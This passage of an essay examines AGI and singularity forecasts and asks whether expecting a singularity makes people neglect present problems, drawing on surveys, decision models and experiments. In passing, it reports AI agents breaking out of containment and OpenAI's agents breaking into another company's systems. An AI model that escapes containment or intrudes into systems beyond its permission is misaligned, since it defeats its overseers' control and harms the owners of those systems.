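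The Metaculus date for general AI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. In the site's question list of July 2026, it was October 2032. 80,000 Hours attributes the first shift to disappointment with the reasoning models of early 2025. Their skill in mathematics and programming didn't carry over to everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and more than two thirds of their improvement came from longer thinking time, which is expensive to extend. New coding agents then brought the dates forward in early 2026.

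Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general AI", with easier criteria, and its forecast does look like Shermer's joke. In July 2025, the forecast date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027, 22 months away. A year later it was August 2028, 25 months away. AI improved a great deal during that year, so a receding date doesn't prove that a technology has stalled.

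The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has moved its forecasts back and forth the most. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. By the end of that year the group had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the group's dates forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon had grown faster than expected. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, a change that readers who were less impressed have no reason to accept.

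In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to a forecast of 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had still put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

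Their main reason was a new estimate from METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the increase due to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that some people were treating a possible outcome as the expected one, and advised readers to prepare for it without relying on it.

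| Forecasters | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | general AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2023 | machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI recognised by a panel, if before 2100 | 2047 |
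| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI recognised by a panel, if before 2100 | 2050 |

### Why a date for human-level AI is not a date for a singularity

None of the events in the table is a singularity, though people easily confuse them with one. Brooks mocked the followers of a "Singularity prophet" for expecting the singularity in 2029. He probably meant Kurzweil, who predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045.

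Forecasters asked about both the arrival of AGI and the scale of AI's impact treat them as separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where the top level is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, they gave the top level an 11 percent chance. Their answers on AGI imply about a 20 percent chance that it arrives by 2039. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, but they suggest that many experts can imagine AGI arriving without transforming everything at once.

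Metaculus has a separate question about the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence. In early 2025 its users expected that gap to be about 42 months, according to a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The forecast for weakly general AI was then October 2027, which puts superintelligence in the spring of 2031. On the same page, the forecast for the first general AI was July 2032, more than a year after superintelligence. Adding medians is imprecise, and different people may have answered each question. But the order makes sense if forecasters expected machines to surpass people at thinking before they could handle the robotics that the definition of general AI requires.

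The superhuman AI researcher comes closest to the start of a singularity, because AI would then be doing the research that improves AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with the company's finding in September that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration. That is a larger effect than one would expect from the steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a runaway requires the speedup to keep growing, so even if the 2027 forecast is correct, whether a runaway follows still depends on r.

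## How waiting for a singularity could discourage present work

Someone who believes the earliest of these forecasts may reasonably ask whether to start anything that takes thirty years. Some critics of the singularity worry about exactly that reaction. They fear passivity, which means doing less about a present problem because one expects a future event to solve it, worsen it beyond remedy or make it irrelevant. Four different beliefs could lead there:

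1. A singularity will come whatever we do.
2. It will solve our problems for us.
3. It will destroy us anyway.
4. It matters so much that it should have the attention and money now going to other problems.

People who hold the last belief may work very hard, and they are passive only about the problems they leave behind.

### "It will come whatever we do"

In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel complained that in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, people need only "sit back, eat popcorn" and let the future play out like a film. Thiel doesn't think the future is a fixed thing that arrives while people sleep. For the same reason, he rejected a question from the economist Tyler Cowen about the "great stagnation", the slow progress outside computing. Cowen had asked what number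 someone should watch while he took a long nap, so that they could tell him when the stagnation was over. In Thiel's view, it will never end if everybody takes a nap, so his complaint applies to gloomy forecasts as much as to hopeful ones.

Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint, although he wanted a singularity and was working towards one. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that Kurzweil "believes in the inevitability of his curves, not in activism". A forecaster who tells people that they can improve the chances of a good singularity by doing some particular thing admits that it might go badly, or not happen, if they don't. Yudkowsky's explanation was that Kurzweil argued against this possibility because admitting it sounds like a weakness in a debate. He suggested that Kurzweil could show that he wanted to influence events by using his next book to urge students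 to enter relevant professions, or by paying for some research.

The evidence for this is one man's account of his conversations with a more famous rival, and Kurzweil's 2005 book did mention dangers that people could work to prevent. But the explanation is good and also applies to other forecasters. "This will happen by 2045" is easier to remember without the condition that enough people do the necessary work, and listeners who hear only the short version may conclude that nobody has to do anything.

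Ancient philosophers called this kind of reasoning the idle argument. According to *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995), it claims to show that trying to control one's fate is futile, and so could lead anyone it persuades into a life of inaction. The Roman statesman and philosopher Cicero recorded it in *de Fato*, his treatise on fate. The passage, which *The Lazy Argument* also translates, goes roughly like this:

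1. If fate has decided that you will recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has decided that you won't recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has decided one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The standard answer comes from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC. He held that fate can determine both an outcome and the steps that lead to it. Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, because wrestling takes two people. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor, so the first premise is false.

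Philosophers still disagree about how well the Stoics can answer the Lazy Argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) finds that one later version of it succeeds against them. But Chrysippus' answer is easier to apply to Kurzweil than to Stoicism, because a forecast of a singularity doesn't require everything to be fated. Kurzweil's curves describe what engineers achieved by working. Transistor counts kept doubling because the chip industry increased its research effort eighteenfold, and the doubling would have stopped if engineers had stayed home because they thought it was inevitable.

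The idle argument is closer to the truth for a single person, because one engineer among hundreds of thousands will hardly change when a singularity arrives. That may be a reason not to work on bringing one about, but it isn't a reason to neglect other problems, such as malaria. An eclipse will come whatever we do, and nobody gives up other work because of it. To justify doing less about malaria, a believer also has to expect that a singularity will eliminate the disease or wipe out humanity.

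### "It will solve our problems"

In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Kurzweil wrote that after the singularity people will reverse ageing and illness, stop pollution, and solve world hunger and poverty. If all that is twenty years away, a programme that reduces poverty slowly over fifty years looks like a poor investment.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a reply to Kurzweil, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson denied that the prospects of superintelligent AI and uploaded brains "obviate the need to address mundane matters such as war, poverty, disease, climate change". He thought both were less likely within a century than people commonly supposed, though he shared many of Kurzweil's values. He would have pressed a button to end disease and death after about five seconds' hesitation, and he thought machines that argued for their rights with wit and originality should have them.

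Aaronson gave several reasons for not spending his own life on the singularity. The most important came from mathematics, where researchers facing an impossible question learn to look for an easier one they would have to answer first. He also thought that the further away a goal is, the more likely we are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

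Yudkowsky replied under the post that Aaronson had mistaken his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He said that aircraft and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were a hundred years away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, responded to Aaronson's closing suggestion that people might first bring the Enlightenment to the rest of the world. He didn't think humanity could put off dealing with advanced technology until it had achieved universal well-being, and proposed a division of labour instead.

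Aaronson has since changed his mind about the date. In *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 post, he recalled telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might plausibly take thousands of years. He had thought this was radical uncertainty, but in hindsight he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay the same. By the time he wrote the post, he had accepted a two-year position at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025), he reported that an AI model had helped him with a proof in his own specialty, though it almost certainly couldn't have written the whole paper.

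By September 2026, Aaronson had gone much further, writing in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the singularity "has already started" but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads the dishwasher. He pointed to AI agents that had broken out of containment and to a rush of solved mathematical problems. His test was whether the news of the past few weeks would have looked to him, twenty years earlier, like the beginning of a singularity. That is a fair test of whether he should have changed his mind, but it doesn't show that AI is improving itself at an accelerating rate.

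His new position undermines only part of his old argument. He was wrong to treat the date as remote, and he says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes. But he hasn't claimed that AI will take care of war and poverty, and that same summer he was still writing angrily about wars and elections. His 2008 post made it easy to think that mundane problems deserve work because the singularity is far away. If it might be near, the case for working on them has to rest on other reasons, such as the harm they do in the meantime and the chance that AI never solves them.

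### When waiting is rational

Sometimes waiting for better technology is the best plan. The astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues showed this with a simple but mathematically sound model of large calculations in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999).

They assumed that the speed of the computers a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. A calculation that needs *N* months on today's best machine will therefore need N · 2^(−s/18) months on a machine bought *s* months from now. If the astronomers wait *s* months and then buy, they finish after

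s + N · 2^(−s/18) months.

Take a calculation that needs 60 months, or five years, on today's machine.

| Wait before buying | Calculation then takes | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 37.8 months | 49.8 months |
| 21.7 months | 26 months | 47.7 months |
| 36 months | 15 months | 51 months |
| 52 months | 8.1 months | 60.1 months |

If a calculation would take five years on today's computers, and computers double in speed every 18 months, the best plan is to wait about 1.8 years before buying one. The calculation would then finish about 4.0 years from now, a year sooner than by starting at once. At first, each month of waiting shortens the calculation by about 2.3 months. This saving shrinks as computers improve, and once the calculation would take 26 months (18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), waiting another month saves less than a month.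 So anyone whose calculation would take less than 26 months today should start immediately. Gottbrath and colleagues found this threshold reassuring, because without it waiting would always be worthwhile and nobody would get anything done.

Other scientists checked the advice. One team of astronomers had built its own parallel computer, and *Computational Asteroseismology* reports that the team's project fell below the threshold, so starting at once was better than waiting a year. *Simulations* (2012) compares a group that starts now with one that waits, using the same 26-month threshold, and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If it failed on the day the second group began waiting, that group would finish its five-year calculation after almost seven years.

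People who postpone work until a singularity are applying the same reasoning to problems that differ from a calculation in two ways.

A half-finished calculation helps nobody, so the astronomers care only about the finishing date, but most work on poverty or disease does some good before it is complete. Suppose the 60 months of work consist of many small jobs, each of which removes an equal share of some harm. If people start now, the harm falls steadily to zero over 60 months, and the total equals 30 months of the full harm. If they wait 21.7 months and then finish in 26, they suffer the full harm while they wait and half of it, on average, while they work, for a total of 34.7 months. They finish a year sooner but suffer more harm overall. Waiting about four months would be very slightly better than starting at once, with a total of 29.7 months, but that is far shorter than a wait for a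 singularity. And if the problem itself doubles every 18 months, as an epidemic easily can, the job grows as fast as the tools improve, and every month of waiting is wasted.

Somebody also has to build the better tools. The astronomers could wait because chip engineers kept working and other customers kept buying computers, which paid for the next generation. Waiting works for one research group but fails if everyone does it, which is Thiel's point about the nap. The astronomers also had a fairly reliable doubling time to plan with, whereas forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades.

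### A remedy that might become unnecessary

Because the date of a singularity is uncertain, whether waiting makes sense depends on how confident someone is that one will come soon. Suppose a remedy for some problem costs 10 units now and yields benefits worth 1 unit a year for 30 years, or until a singularity solves the problem, if that happens sooner. For simplicity, assume that a singularity solves it in year 5 with probability *p* and otherwise doesn't solve it within the 30 years.

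Suppose a remedy costs 10 units and yields 5 if the singularity comes and 30 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the singularity comes, the expected benefit is 5*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 25*p*, which exceeds the cost as long as *p* is below 0.8.

| Chance that a singularity solves the problem in year 5 | Expected benefit | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 20 |
| 25% | 23.75 | 13.75 |
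| 50% | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 6.25 | −3.75 |

Waiting is the better choice only if the probability of rescue within five years is above 80 percent. Someone who puts that probability at 50 percent should still pay for the remedy, because it costs much less than the damage that would follow if no rescue came.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the remedy cost 20, waiting would be the better choice above 40 percent. If the singularity came in year 9 instead of year 5, waiting would be better only above 95 percent, and if it came in year 10 or later, waiting would never be better. Giving distant benefits less weight than immediate ones, as economists usually do, would also lower the threshold somewhat.

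The probability also has to include the chance that very capable AI, once it arrives, would quickly solve this particular problem. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a singularity within five years, and 80 percent sure that it would then solve the problem at once, has only a 72 percent chance of seeing it solved that way and should still support work on it now. As Kelly points out, experiments take calendar time, so a cure that a machine designs in year 5 may still need years of trials. Hospitals and governments are also slow to adopt new technology, which would add to the delay.

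### Projects that lose value when time is short

Although the remedy remains worthwhile even at a fairly high chance of a singularity, another project might become a better choice. For example, a quick remedy might also cost 10 but yield 4 a year for four years and then stop. Its total yield is 16 whether or not a singularity comes in year 5. Without a singularity, the slow remedy is much better, yielding 30. The quick remedy becomes better once the chance that a singularity solves the problem in year 5 exceeds 56 percent. Someone who expects a singularity soon therefore has a reason to change projects well before having any reason to stop, and the quick remedy stays worthwhile however confident that person becomes.

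| Project | If a singularity is probably near | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets against malaria | keeps most of its value | the benefits come within a few years |
| A power station that takes ten years to build | loses value | most of the benefits come late |
| A proof that nobody urgently needs | loses value | AI may find it sooner, and waiting does little harm |
| A four-year medical trial | may gain value | AI can't shorten the four years but could use the data |
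| Rules for sharing AI profits | gains value | they have to be in place before the profits |

The medical trial is the least obvious case. If machines will soon be able to analyse any data almost instantly, collecting the data will be the slow step, and each month's delay in starting the trial will delay the result by a month. AlphaFold also depended on data that laboratories had collected over decades.

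Thorstad gives the example of "windfall clauses", which some writers have proposed for sharing AI profits. Under these clauses, technology companies promise to redistribute profits above a certain level. Thorstad doubts the singularity but accepts that if it were coming, such clauses would be among the most important policy issues today and would deserve "herculean efforts".

The astronomers' calculation fits mathematics best, because leaving a theorem unproved seldom hurts anyone. Aaronson no longer expects anyone to need him to prove one. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, from May 2026, describes graduate students who came to his office after an AI had solved a famous problem in geometry. They were "morose" and wondered whether everything might soon be over for young mathematicians. By September he had no idea what to tell such students about their careers. His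 reports concern a few people in one of the fields where AI has advanced fastest, so they aren't evidence of how students of nursing or civil engineering feel.

Training, like the power station, takes years to pay off. But a student who skips it because they expect a singularity can't easily get those years back if the singularity never comes, and people also learn for reasons other than pay. Aaronson spent part of that summer teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at a camp. He wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that the camp ran "in conscious defiance" of AI that could already solve its puzzles better than any human. AI's ability to solve the puzzles doesn't make the camp pointless if the goal is for the children to learn.

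Believing in a singularity can also push people into drastic action. Thorstad discusses people who hope that future machines will revive their minds from preserved brains. Someone who expects the singularity soon might accept the cost of preservation, or even choose to undergo the fatal procedure while still alive. Waiting would be much safer, even if it turned out to be a mistake.

### "It will destroy us anyway"

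The calculation is the same if the singularity kills everyone in year 5 instead of solving the problem, because the remedy's benefits end then either way. A remedy that costs 10 is therefore worth buying unless the chance of catastrophe is above 80 percent. Even if catastrophe in year 5 were certain, any remedy that cost less than 5 would be worth buying for the good it does before then.

Fear differs from hope because people who expect a catastrophe can try to prevent it. Suppose they lower its probability from 50 to 49 percent. The expected benefit of our remedy rises by 0.25. That gain is small, but a country with a thousand such programmes would gain 250, enough to pay for 25 more, even without counting the value of the lives themselves. So a believer in catastrophe has a strong reason to work on prevention, unless no one can affect the outcome.

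The case for expecting catastrophe gives little reason to think it is unavoidable. In Thorstad's reconstruction, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument concludes that humanity may soon suffer a catastrophe "absent significant corrective measures". Despair requires the separate claim that no corrective measure would work, which needs its own evidence.

Vinge rejected the idea that waiting for a singularity makes present work pointless. In Think:Act Magazine's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he said that even if we have little hope of understanding the world after a singularity, "we can influence the initial conditions". He thought the speed of the transition might be the greatest danger. A "soft takeoff" lasting years or decades would give planners time to react. A "hard takeoff" might take a few months or even hours, which is too fast for any human planning, so its possibility is a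 reason to prepare early.

He also gave believers a reason to work on older dangers. He thought that, if a singularity was possible at all, only the kind of civilisation-ending catastrophe that people already worry about could prevent or postpone it. Anyone who looks forward to the singularity therefore has a stake in preventing nuclear war in the meantime.

Several believers have responded with work. Yudkowsky is the clearest case. In 2001, according to Thorstad, he called reaching the singularity as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life", but he later became one of the best-known people warning about it. Aaronson's September post urges mathematical researchers to join colleagues who have moved into alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One of those colleagues, the theoretical physicist Mike Winer, left academic physics for the Alignment Research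 Center in Berkeley. These people chose to write about their reactions, though, and someone who gave up in despair would be much less likely to publish an essay about it.

### Attention and money

The other three beliefs could make people idle, whereas the objection about resources concerns people who are working on the wrong thing. Thorstad begins his paper with a complaint from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, convened to discuss the field's long-term future. The panel regretted a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes" while overlooking the many other opportunities and challenges of AI. Thorstad suggests bias, transparency and distorted labour markets as better-supported concerns.

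He also argues that the singularity hypothesis significantly affected charitable giving through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He says it helped move donations from global health and development to "longtermist" causes, which aim to protect the distant future, including from self-improving AI. If he is right, the expectation of a singularity has already deprived some poor people of help.

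Thorstad cites several books and papers for the shift but gives no figures. He says a later section will show the effect, but that section discusses what would follow if the hypothesis were false, not how much donors gave to each cause. His claim may well be true, but figures for each cause's share of donations wouldn't be enough to establish it. Suppose donors give $100 million, of which $80 million goes to global health. Worries about AI then attract new donors, the total rises to $200 million, and global health receives $110 million. Its share has fallen from 80 to 55 percent, but it receives $30 million more. To show that concern about the singularity took money from the poor, someone would have to estimate what the same donors would have given without that concern.

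Moving money from a large field to a serious danger that almost nobody works on can also be reasonable, because the first few million dollars spent on the danger may do more good than the next few million would in the large field. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his main argument that the singularity is improbable. A donor who gives it a 10 percent chance and one who gives it a 0.01 percent chance can both calculate correctly and support different causes.

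In his 2008 post, Aaronson suggested a less demanding way to divide the work. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, just as a few should worry about asteroid collisions. Because capable people were already doing so, everyone else had less need to. This division follows comparative advantage, the principle that people should specialise in whatever they do best relative to others, and it allows a society to prepare for a singularity without neglecting problems such as malaria. The number of people who should work on each problem still depends on how likely and how close the singularity is, and Aaronson changed his advice to his colleagues when his estimate changed.

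### Passivity caused by disbelief

People who don't expect a singularity also have reasons to do nothing. Kelly argued that intelligence alone can't solve problems that need experiments, and concluded, "Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax." But his argument counts only against an overnight transformation, so it gives no reason to relax about one that takes ten years.

In the mid-2010s, soon after a group of leading thinkers and executives called for safeguards on AI, a self-described singularity sceptic dismissed the singularity as "an Artificial Problem" in a commentary for GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston. The commentator argued that nobody had yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba, and that people should keep their fantasies in check until somebody did. About a decade later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Anyone who had put off work on safeguards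 until machines seemed intelligent would have had very little time to do it. Safeguards against such agents are useful even if no intelligence explosion ever happens.

Thorstad gives a more careful case for delay. If powerful AI is still far away, safety research on today's systems may prove irrelevant, just as safety methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might be of little use for today's neural networks. Later generations will also know more, have more money and, with luck, face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. This is the astronomers' reasoning applied to AI risk, and it has the same weakness, since later generations will know more only if someone does the research in the meantime. It also requires confidence that the danger is distant, which Aaronson had in 2008.

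People who expect a singularity may neglect malaria because they think machines will cure it. People who don't expect one have no such excuse and ought to work harder on malaria, but they may neglect the risks of AI. A modest precaution against dangerous AI can be worth its cost even to someone who thinks the danger unlikely, for the same reason that a malaria programme can be worth its cost to someone who thinks a singularity probable.

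Low expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Thiel told Cowen that a history of failure discourages people, so that "failure begets failure". He thought no sensible parent would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering, while success in software kept drawing more people into the field. Fusion research may have suffered this way. If students and governments hear for long enough that a technology is always thirty years away, fewer students will study it and fewer governments will fund it, which lengthens the delay.

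## Evidence that such expectations change what people do

Stories about individual students or investors can't show whether expecting a singularity makes people work less on present problems. A convincing test would change people's expectations at random and then measure what they do.

Researchers could test whether expecting AI to solve a problem makes people do less about it. They could tell half of a large group that AI will very probably eliminate malaria within ten years, and tell the other half about something unrelated. Everyone would then receive a small bonus, which they could give to a malaria charity. If the expectation makes people passive, fewer people in the first half would give. A study with about 2,300 people in each half would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the share of givers from 40 to 36 percent.

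The researchers would also have to check that people believed the message, because a message that doesn't change anyone's expectations can't test the idea. They would have to measure money or work given, not talk, because people may talk less about malaria while still donating every month, or talk about it constantly and give nothing.

### Stories of catastrophe and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related claim by critics of AI "doomsday" talk, that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans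 and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, AI's immediate harms, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers came to suspect that this question combined two others, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

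The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such stories distract people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | P | P, adjusted |
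|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many would produce three or four p-values below 0.05 by chance alone, so they also adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

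Only one of the seven changes is a fall, and it didn't reappear when the measurement was repeated with more people. A small study can miss a real effect, but a calculation from the third study's published P values suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points out of ten is unlikely for any of the three ratings.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or misinformation a few minutes later. It is much weaker evidence about whether it makes them passive. The headlines hardly changed what people expected. Belief in AI's capability to cause an existential disaster rose by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, and the increase was no longer significant after adjustment. People whose expectations change that little have hardly any reason to change their plans. Participants also read the alarming headlines in addition to their usual news, whereas a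 newspaper that prints a story about extinction may have to drop one about bias. The questions also reminded everyone of the immediate harms.

The experiments are also about AI as a threat, so they don't show what happens when people expect AI to rescue them. The main results measure concern, which people can express without doing anything. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI and how important people considered other societal issues. Both measures are closer to the question here, but the article's main text doesn't report those results.

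Institutions could be distracted even if individuals aren't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that concern about extinction has not drawn resources away from current harms. Settling this would require an estimate of what funders and regulators would have done without that concern, and Thorstad's claim about charitable giving lacks the same kind of estimate.

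### Carbon removal as a test of expected rescue

The closest evidence on how people act when they expect a future technology to rescue them comes from climate research. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air, for example with machines that filter the air. Critics worry that the promise of removing carbon dioxide later will weaken efforts to emit less now. Researchers call this "moral hazard" or "mitigation deterrence".

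Kaitlin Raimi of the University of Michigan and her colleagues considered two opposite effects of hearing about carbon removal. People might wrongly believe that it is enough and support other climate policies less, an effect called moral hazard. Or such an unusual measure might make the danger seem more serious and increase their support. The Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* reports that the study found no evidence of moral hazard.

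In an earlier online experiment with 984 American adults, however, learning about certain kinds of carbon removal made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly weakened support for cutting emissions. The effect was modest, but the warning about passivity assumes the same mechanism.

Both of those experiments measured opinions. In a pair of experiments that Baiman (2022) quoted to a mailing list on carbon removal, players decided how much to invest in reducing a simulated climate risk. One player, the policymaker, could also use geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counteract warming. The other players invested the same amount whether or not the policymaker used it, and whether or not anyone mentioned it. The experimenters did find "moral hazard anticipation", meaning that people expected others to reduce their efforts, although they didn't. If the same is true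 of the singularity, fear of passivity could be more common than passivity. But a game lasts minutes, and the players know they are in an experiment.

Reviews of the climate literature explain part of the disagreement. *Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?* (2023) finds that researchers define the problem differently and that their definitions affect how serious they think it is. A survey that detects changes in voters' opinions won't detect a change in a government's plans.

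Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to reach net zero by 2050. Without carbon removal, it has to cut emissions to 0. If its planners assume that machines will remove 30 units a year, they need to cut only to 30. If the machines then remove just 10, the country still emits a net 20 units a year that it could have avoided, even if its citizens care about the climate as much as before.

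Markusson et al., in *Beyond doing both*, warn that carbon removal may never reach a large enough scale, which would leave societies that depend on it stuck with high emissions. They cite estimates that mitigation deterrence could push warming 0.3 to 1.5 degrees above the international limit of 1.5 degrees. These estimates describe the damage possible if governments rely too heavily on the technology, not how much governments have already cut back their efforts to reduce emissions because of it.

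The results apply only partly to a singularity. Carbon removal is expensive, and advocates usually present it as an addition to cutting emissions. A singularity, as Kurzweil describes it, would solve the whole problem and many others, so a believer has more reason to wait. But most people find a singularity harder to believe in than carbon removal, so a message about it might strongly affect a few people and leave the rest unaffected. An average over thousands of participants could easily miss that effect. The planning example applies more closely, because a government that counted on AI to cut its health costs in 2040 could underfund hospitals today even if no voter had heard of a singularity.

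### Saving for a future that might not need it

Saving is a way to provide for the future, and economists can measure it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to look for beliefs about advanced AI in financial markets. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to kill everyone or to make them so much richer that an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Either expectation should raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), because fewer people will want to lend and more will want to borrow.

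A common textbook formula shows how large the effect could be:

real interest rate = ρ + m + θ · g

Here ρ (rho) is impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With an impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent, no extinction risk and a θ of 1, the rate is 3 percent. It rises to 21 percent if people expect growth of 20 percent, and to 8 percent if they expect normal growth but a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction. If they expect 20 percent growth only in the last ten years of a thirty-year loan, the average rate still rises to about 9 percent.

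Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument as a forum post. They thought that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Either way, investors as a group weren't behaving as if AI would soon make saving unnecessary. A minority of believers could still have stopped saving, because interest rates mainly reflect the choices of people with the most money to lend.

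Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. It might bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expected AI to lead to an expensive treatment that added thirty healthy years to people's lives, for example, might save more than ever.

More recent evidence also goes against the simple prediction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't easily explain the drop. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast.

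Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously. If so, good news about AI seems to have made them more willing to hold long-term bonds, which is the opposite of giving up on the future. One possible reason is that they fear for their incomes and want a safe investment. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which the developer keeps to itself. Investors therefore seem to react to who will profit from AI as well as to how fast it advances.

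Even a rise in interest rates wouldn't prove that people had become passive. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's jobs and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so every household has a reason to build up wealth beforehand. Expecting advanced AI raises interest rates in this model too, even though it makes households compete harder. Maresca calibrated the model to real forecasts of AI's arrival, but nobody has shown that actual families behave this way.

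The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked a special set of questions in a national survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again a year later. In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (2026), Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler report that about 10 percent of respondents in the second round feared losing their own job to AI, and 60 percent expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that more workers expected to save less, and links this to fears about AI and possibly to the cost of living.

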